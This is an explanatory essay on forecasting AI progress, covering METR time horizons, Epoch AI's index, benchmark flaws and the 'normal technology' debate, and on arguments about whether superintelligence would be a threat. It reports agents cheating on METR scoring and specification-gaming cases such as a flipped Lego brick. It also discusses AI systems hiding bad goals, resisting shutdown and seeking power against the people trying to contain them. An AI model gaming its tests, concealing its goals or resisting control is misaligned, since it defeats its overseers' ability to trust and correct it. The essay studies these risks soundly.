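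METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

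### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and later models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI links many benchmarks together through the models that have taken more than one of them. Its statistical method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, and looks for the values that best reproduce the actual scores:

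predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius.

Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says Epoch AI has measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

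The two measures show much the same trend. The investor and author Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

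The same progress is linear when measured on the index and exponential when measured in hours, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale is the right one, for the same reason that a gap between two benchmark scores doesn't show how much better one model is. A forecast on either scale can still be useful, as long as it is treated only as a forecast of what that scale measures.

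### From 16 hours to a working month

To get from 16 hours to one working month, or 167 hours, the 50% horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 16, or about 10.4. That takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4, doublings. The table shows how long this would take at each of three doubling times, and does the same for a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a month | Time to reach a year |
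|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

Counting from April 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive between February 2027 and April 2028, depending on the doubling time. That range spans 14 months, and the range for the second target spans 29, so the forecast gets less precise the further it extends.

The November update allows a rough check. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, five months after the starting point. In that time, a horizon of 16 hours should have grown to about 53 hours at the fastest rate, 38 at the middle rate and 26 at the slowest. Astra's horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the middle rate, which doubles every four months. But 16 hours was only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's horizon. If the true figure was 25 hours, growth to 40 by September would imply a doubling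 time of more than seven months. The new suite also contains different tasks, so some of the change may come from the test.

### What a month-long horizon would leave open

The calculation uses the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is four hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.4 doublings, which is nearly 22 months instead of 14 if the horizon doubles every four months. Anyone who wants to hand over a month's work without checking it needs a success rate above 80%.

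The trend also describes a particular kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best evaluation designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

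Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% horizon at perhaps two or three hours, whereas the benchmark suggests a week. At 80% reliability, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

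Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If so, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings, which puts the real figures only eight months behind the forecasts at the four-month rate. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A widening gap would mean that the forecast growth rate is wrong, whereas a constant one would only delay the forecast. Four months of data can't settle this, particularly as researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

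Finally, the calculation doesn't go beyond human level. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it, so a task that no person can do has no length. A model with a one-year horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a competent contractor a year. Such a model would be extraordinary, especially if it worked quickly and in thousands of copies, but it wouldn't necessarily be superintelligent.

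### Faults in the measurements

A suite with too few long tasks can't precisely measure a model that solves most of the suite. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a horizon of one hour. The central estimate implies that the horizon doubled every 3.4 months over that year, while the low end of the interval implies five months and the high end two. Adding longer tasks helps only if someone knows how long they take people to complete. In January, METR had timed people on five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was using estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

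Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of their doublings in those years took little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth since then, because it started from a horizon of an hour, which is already above that range.

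Agents sometimes cheat by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to count those runs. If a model passes 12 of 20 day-long tasks, four of them by cheating, its success rate is 60% when the cheats count as passes, 40% when they count as failures and 50% when the reviewers exclude them. The rule therefore determines whether the model's horizon is longer than a day, shorter than a day or exactly a day. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the resulting figures as not robust.

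Sometimes a benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%, so a plateau in scores would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, so an upward trend might partly reflect memory.

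A score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The best earlier score was Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July. Going from 30.2% to 99.9% is a rise of about 70 points in six weeks, but more than half of it comes from the change of harness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with earlier scores, and it is more than double the July score. The 99.9% result measures what the model can do with good supporting software.

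### Whether growth will continue

The simplest reason to expect growth to continue is that it hasn't slowed. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its original data much better than a straight line. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the data showed no sign of levelling off. But METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. So we can't tell from the data where a ceiling would be, even if there is one.

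Evidence from inside the laboratories suggests that AI capabilities may be growing faster than before. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their finding that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The evidence of acceleration depends partly on which models are included. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit an unchanged rate with one jump at Mythos, but the unreleased ones can't. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending explains much of it. METR also allows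 that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

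Beyond the next year or so, money becomes a serious limit. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing almost fivefold every five years, it would reach about $5.8 trillion in 2035, roughly 5% of what the world economy produces today, and about a quarter of today's output by 2040. Investors will pay for that only if revenue grows to match. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build, and the supply of good human writing to train on is finite. Developers have partly overcome the shortage of text by rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding. That works less well where nobody can quickly check the answer, which is where models are still weakest.

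The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. This decline mostly reflects the test's limit, because no model can score more than 100% and gains have to shrink as scores approach it. El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, cites the decline as evidence that returns are already collapsing. But Epoch AI's index, which keeps adding harder tests, rose by 17 points over the thirteen months to September 2026. El Louadi has a stronger argument when he says that companies have relied on rapidly growing inputs for their progress, because a trend that depends on such inputs will slow when their growth slows.

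### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi also writes that, sixty years after Good's paper, there are "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion, and that no system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. He anticipates the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and replies that after so long, people should consider a near-term catastrophe less likely.

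He is right to reject the slogan. Absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the thing, if real, would probably have shown itself by now. An empty fridge is good evidence that there is no milk in the house, but an empty bookcase isn't. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are almost no evidence for or against the claim that an AI able to do all AI research would set one off. Nobody had built such an AI by November 2026, and without one there would be no explosion whether the claim was true or false. The probability of seeing no explosion is therefore close to 1 in both cases, so seeing none barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

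Sixty years without human-level AI count against claims with dates, such as Good's failed forecast for the twentieth century. They also count, less decisively, against the idea that human-level AI is easy to build. Suppose someone in 1965 thought it equally likely that AI was "easy", with a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, or "hard", with a 0.5% chance. The chance of sixty years without it is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%, if AI is easy and 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%, if it is hard. The odds shift from even to 4.6 to 1 in favour of "hard". This supports El Louadi's caution about dates, but the calculation uses only the time elapsed. A forecaster also has to account for the growth of horizons from minutes to days in three years.

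His best evidence is his claim that every experiment explicitly designed to test self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Those systems had some opportunity to keep improving, so their failure is stronger evidence than the lack of self-improvement over decades when nobody could try it. How much stronger depends on how capable the systems were and what they were trying to do. His examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose gains he says levelled off after a few extra steps of reasoning. Those models were thinking for longer about a question, which is quite different from designing a better model.

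He also points out that people, not models, conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. As of November 2026, OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research. This is good evidence that AI research hasn't been fully automated yet, but it isn't evidence of what would happen afterwards. If AI took over nearly all the research at a laboratory, and the laboratory's models kept improving at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index for years, the lack of acceleration would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

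## Asking what greater intelligence could achieve

Measured trends show how well AI does the tasks people set for it, but not how much a more capable AI could change the world. That also depends on materials, money, time and people's cooperation. A mediocre general with an army can change far more than a genius in solitary confinement. Someone can therefore accept that AI will far surpass human intelligence and still expect the effects to be slow or limited.

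### Where extra thinking stops helping

Some questions can only be answered by experiment. To learn whether a drug lowers the death rate over five years, researchers must give it to some patients, withhold it from others and wait five years. A more intelligent researcher would pick a better drug and design a better trial, but would still have to wait five years for the result.

Other systems are unpredictable in principle. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. If meteorologists measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately, the error would need about ten more doublings to spoil the forecast, so forecasts would stay useful for about twenty days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days. *The Power of Intelligence* considers a superintelligence with unlimited computing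 power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. If such a machine couldn't do something, nothing less intelligent could do it either.

Many tasks also reward thinking only up to a point. A superintelligence can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if both players avoid mistakes. Forecasting may be similar. The Brier score measures a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information makes an event *p* likely and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

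p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Better judgement can shrink only the second term. If *p* is 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.22. A forecaster who judged the same information perfectly would say 70%, for an expected score of 0.21.

Finally, a good idea changes little until people act on it, and institutions adopt new technology slowly. This is the main theme of the best-known sceptical account.

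### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society too, but over decades.

They divide the process into four stages. The examples below are ones that Narayanan uses in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

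| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Safety testing, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps | The time people need to change their habits |
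| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms adapt | Software personalised to an extreme degree | Reorganisation, regulation and politics |

The stages form a loop, because developers learn from real use what to improve next. The speed of the loop depends on the task. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because every improvement needed testing on real roads, and safety limited how much driving each new version could do. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by Steve Newman for Second Thoughts, describes a problem that only real use revealed, in which Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot and began honking at one another in the middle of the night.

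The health-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

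A technology can spread slowly even when it works well. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing factories until they redesigned them around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

This history is a good guide to how established organisations adopt a new technology, but a new company can design itself around AI from the start. Newman suggests that start-ups, or countries with few regulations, might outcompete cautious rivals. AI might also fit into existing jobs without the kind of reorganisation that electricity required of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and legal liability to restrain start-ups where mistakes have serious consequences. That is convincing for hospitals, but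 less so for software, where a company can often test a change in minutes and reverse it if it fails.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much more power than their distant ancestors, despite nearly the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI and find no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent.

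That comparison proves less than it seems to. They concede that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves, so the pair plays as well as the machine but the person contributes nothing. If the same became true of running a company, people would keep formal control, but the machine would make the decisions.

They think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe human forecasters are already close to the *irreducible error*, the part of the error that comes from chance.

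Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, and that this claim was never about biology. Training and better polling improve human forecasts, and they expect AI to help as well.

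This answers Alexander's argument from evolution, but AI can also read far more than any human team, including local news in every language, and the extra information could move *p* itself closer to 0 or 1. Whether their prediction holds therefore depends on how much useful information human teams leave unread. Forecasting contests between AI and trained teams can test this.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. They dismiss experiments in which people give up a small bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, even an AI that raised far more money than professional canvassers wouldn't refute the prediction. No ethics board would approve an experiment that persuaded people to seriously harm themselves. The prediction also rules out less than it appears to, since politicians and salespeople gain influence mostly by convincing people that their interests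 coincide.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to change their conclusions, because a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the machine. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If outside bottlenecks were as firm as they argue, recursive self-improvement shouldn't matter so much. They also wrote in the guide, in September 2025, that the field was nowhere close to achieving it. Fourteen months later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence.

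The later article sorts views by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and they criticise the belief, which they attribute to many AI executives, that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks.

Some critics think "normal" is a misleading name for this position. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress, over a few decades, towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, his disagreement with many people who expect superintelligence is largely about timing and control.

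The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their reassurance about risk. In a reply from May 2026, they agree that the argument doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore delays AI's benefits more reliably than its harms. For protection against misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on society's ability to defend itself.

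### Hoel's free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more fundamental objection in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that superintelligence would violate the "no free lunch" principle that adapting a brain or a neural network to do one thing better makes it worse at something else. He relies more on this broad principle than on the theorem that Chollet cited.

He compares superintelligence to a "superorganism" that outdoes every living thing in its own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than any microbe. We can define such a creature, but it couldn't exist. In the same way, he argues, no single network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. Like Kelly, he expects specialists to outdo any general intelligence.

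The reply to Kelly works here too, because a superintelligence only has to outperform humans, whereas the superorganism has to outperform every species at its own speciality. A reader commenting on the essay points out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from it. The reader adds that the speed of light limits every vehicle, but a vehicle can be slower than light and still very fast by human standards.

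When Hoel wrote the essay in 2017, he could say that specialised networks were replacing generalists. Since then, general language models have taken over many jobs that once needed dedicated programs, including translation. In a later note he concedes that single systems now do well across many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but still not superintelligence. His principle still gives a reason to expect that even a very capable general system will use specialised programs for chess or arithmetic, as people do.

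### Power without unlimited intelligence

None of these limits stops AI from gaining power through speed and numbers. Suppose an AI reasons no better than a good professional but works ten times as fast and never stops. In the 8,760 hours of a year, it would do work that takes a professional 87,600 hours, or about 44 working years of 2,000 hours each. A hundred thousand copies would do the work of about 4.4 million people.

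Copying also eases one of the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They observe that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI has to learn it slowly on the job. Newman cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of the AI equivalents of its star engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. Only one copy would have to learn the job slowly. Trade secrets and privacy laws would still limit what the copies could take from one company to another.

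A group of copies might also coordinate better than people, who lose a lot of time to meetings, misunderstandings and rivalry. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a paper by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A group of agents could meet that standard even if each were only at human level. Bostrom's definition excludes most organisations, but the difference between the definitions hardly matters to anyone competing with such a group.

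Some early evidence suggests that agents can work as a team. In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied public code. They still thought the project added to the evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck.

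Running many copies of an AI has limits too. A million copies of an AI doctor with a blind spot would all miss the same disease, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion. Running them also takes a lot of computing power.

Even a small advantage in judgement can matter if an AI uses it often enough. A gambler who wins 51% of even-money bets probably won't notice the advantage in an evening, but after 10,000 independent bets of equal size has about a 98% chance of being ahead. Acting well also doesn't always require predicting far ahead. Drivers can't predict the traffic an hour from now, but they cope by reacting to it, and a machine can react much faster.

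A more intelligent system may also be able to learn a great deal from data that people have already collected. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories, which shows that existing results can contain far more than their discoverers extracted. But AlphaFold depended on those decades of experiments, and other fields may have no comparable data.

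### Humans and other species

People who expect superintelligence to be very powerful often point to our history. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees survive. If a modest difference in cognition produced such a large difference in power, a machine somewhat more intelligent than us might gain similar power over us.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about our ancestors weakens the analogy. People with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years, most of that time in small groups with stone tools. Intelligence alone was not enough, because their power came from knowledge and tools that accumulated slowly over many generations. But chimpanzees had just as long and built nothing comparable, so the cognitive difference was necessary for that accumulation.

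An AI wouldn't have to repeat that history, because it starts with most of what humanity has written down. In this respect the analogy understates how quickly an AI could gain power.

The analogy fails more seriously over the position of the weaker side. Chimpanzees didn't design humans, couldn't test them before letting them loose and had no use of human inventions. People can do all of this with AI, and can use one AI system to watch another. Human history therefore shows that a cognitive advantage can turn into overwhelming power when nobody on the other side understands what is happening. It tells us much less about a contest in which the weaker side built the stronger one and can see it coming. (Whether an AI would have any reason to turn its power against people is a separate question.)

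### A ten-year project

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives a way to calculate how much faster thinking would help. If a fraction *f* of a project is thinking, and the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three of waiting for experiments, *f* is 0.7. Thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 3.7 years, and instantaneous thinking shortens it to three. Almost all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, and no level of intelligence can bring the time below three years if the experiments stay the same.

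But a more intelligent researcher might run the experiments differently. Suppose there are twelve, each taking three months, and each result decides which of two experiments comes next. A laboratory can start the next experiment and both of its possible successors at once, then discard the successor it turns out not to need. That covers two stages in three months instead of six, but requires three experiments instead of two. Running more stages at once saves more time but wastes more work.

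| Stages run at once | Time spent waiting | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 12 |
| 2 | 18 months | 18 |
| 3 | 12 months | 28 |
| 12 | 3 months | 4,095 |

A laboratory can therefore cut the wait from three years to one by running little more than twice as many experiments, but cutting it to three months takes hundreds of times as many. This works only if no experiment needs materials from the one before. Shortages of computing power for experiments similarly limit AI research.

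Simulation could help more. If accurate simulations replace eight of the twelve experiments, the other four take a year even when run one after another. Engineers already simulate aircraft this way because they know the relevant equations well. Nobody understands the human body that well, and learning more about it takes experiments.

Simulating experiments or running them side by side can't shorten every wait. If a project includes an experiment that has to follow patients for two years, and nobody can simulate the patients, the project takes at least two years. So anyone who claims AI will compress a century of medical progress into a few years should say which trials it would skip, simulate or run side by side.

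### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

By late 2026 AI had achieved much more in mathematics than in the economy. The main mathematical example is Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if the proof is valid. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, his economic evidence from that spring was that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

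A valid proof would be strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people already know. It would be much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the bottlenecks they describe are weakest in mathematics. A mathematician needs no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check a formal proof.

Ordinary growth fits their view, but many believers in a rapid transformation would also expect it at this stage. Suppose the chance of ordinary growth in 2026 is 95% if AI takes decades to transform the economy, and 80% if it does so by 2035. Seeing ordinary growth then multiplies the odds in favour of "decades" by only about 1.2. If the two probabilities for 2032 were 95% and 10%, ordinary growth that year would multiply the odds by 9.5.

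Figures on how firms use AI are more informative than figures on total output, because they measure a stage between capability and growth. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports US Census Bureau survey data showing that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that adoption was expected to reach 22% within six months. If adoption kept rising by four points every six months, it would reach 80% in about eight years. That would be much faster than electrification, but using AI somewhere in a firm involves far less change than reorganising the firm around it. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer functions.

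Consumer figures are easier to misread. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

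That last example also shows how quickly a barrier can fall. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of extended reasoning rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason at length. A badly designed menu had caused part of the delay that looked like slow human habit. Companies founded around AI would give a better test, because they have no old habits to change. If they overtook much larger rivals across many industries within a few years, that would be strong evidence against a transition lasting decades. But the bottlenecks would very likely lie outside the technology if these companies ran into the same delays over trials, permits and customers' trust.

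## Estimating whether superintelligence would be a threat

A powerful machine isn't necessarily dangerous, so anyone who thinks superintelligence would be a threat has to explain what it would try to do and why people would run it if its aims were bad.

### From capability to danger

The usual explanation of the threat starts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a weak chess program and an unbeatable one both aim at checkmate. Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012 as a claim about what is possible *in principle*. It implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not have to be kind. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people tend to replace it with the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely, which doesn't follow from hostile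 AI being possible.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A machine that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at Go could both use money and computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under this name:

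- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Many of those agents would actually pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim is hard to deny, but an argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

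People who think superintelligence would be a threat argue that developers will struggle to give AI the goals they intend. One problem is that developers have to reward something they can measure. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another problem is that a goal can work in training and fail elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys as a goal, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A capable system with a bad goal would also have a reason to hide it.

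Finally, companies might deploy such a system anyway. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains how this could happen without anyone wanting a disaster. The system might be extremely useful and behave well in tests. If safer methods were slower or performed worse, careful companies would fall behind reckless ones. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but he points out that a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it.

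### What Yudkowsky and Soares add

Many people who accept these steps conclude that the risk is serious. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain. In their 2025 book, they argue that developers grow AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a system's goals are. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

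They add that very few of the goals that might emerge would be best served by a world with free, living people in it, since people use resources and might build a rival machine. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, which they can't repair after launch.

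The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can train a model, study it, discard it and train another, while evolution had no such process for inspecting and correcting human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training selects for good behaviour in tests, so that behaviour reveals little about what a system would do with far more power. Their reply is strong if the first dangerous system is much more capable than anything developers have tested. It is weaker if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, because tests on one are then a much better guide to the next. Their confidence depends partly on how quickly AI improves, and the evidence on that is mixed.

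The claim about goals is also uncertain. A superintelligence with only a slight preference for sparing people might do so if it had to give up very little. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would reliably produce even that preference, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

Being nearly certain that superintelligence would cause disaster requires being even more certain of each step leading to it. Suppose someone builds superintelligence, and disaster then requires four things: its goals are wrong, testing misses this, it acts on them, and people can't stop it. If each has a 95% chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster is 81%. For a 99% chance of disaster, each would need a chance of about 99.75%. The arguments for disaster make it plausible, but they don't support figures that high.

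### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk is invalid. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but say that "intelligence" means *general* intelligence in the first, which is like ours but greater, and *instrumental* intelligence in the second, which is the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent agent can also reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

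Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI say it might work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the board would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider this, but would need a standard to judge it by. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, it still has the paperclip goal, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. That standard will nearly always favor keeping its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens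 to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. Even then, the first machine is choosing whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

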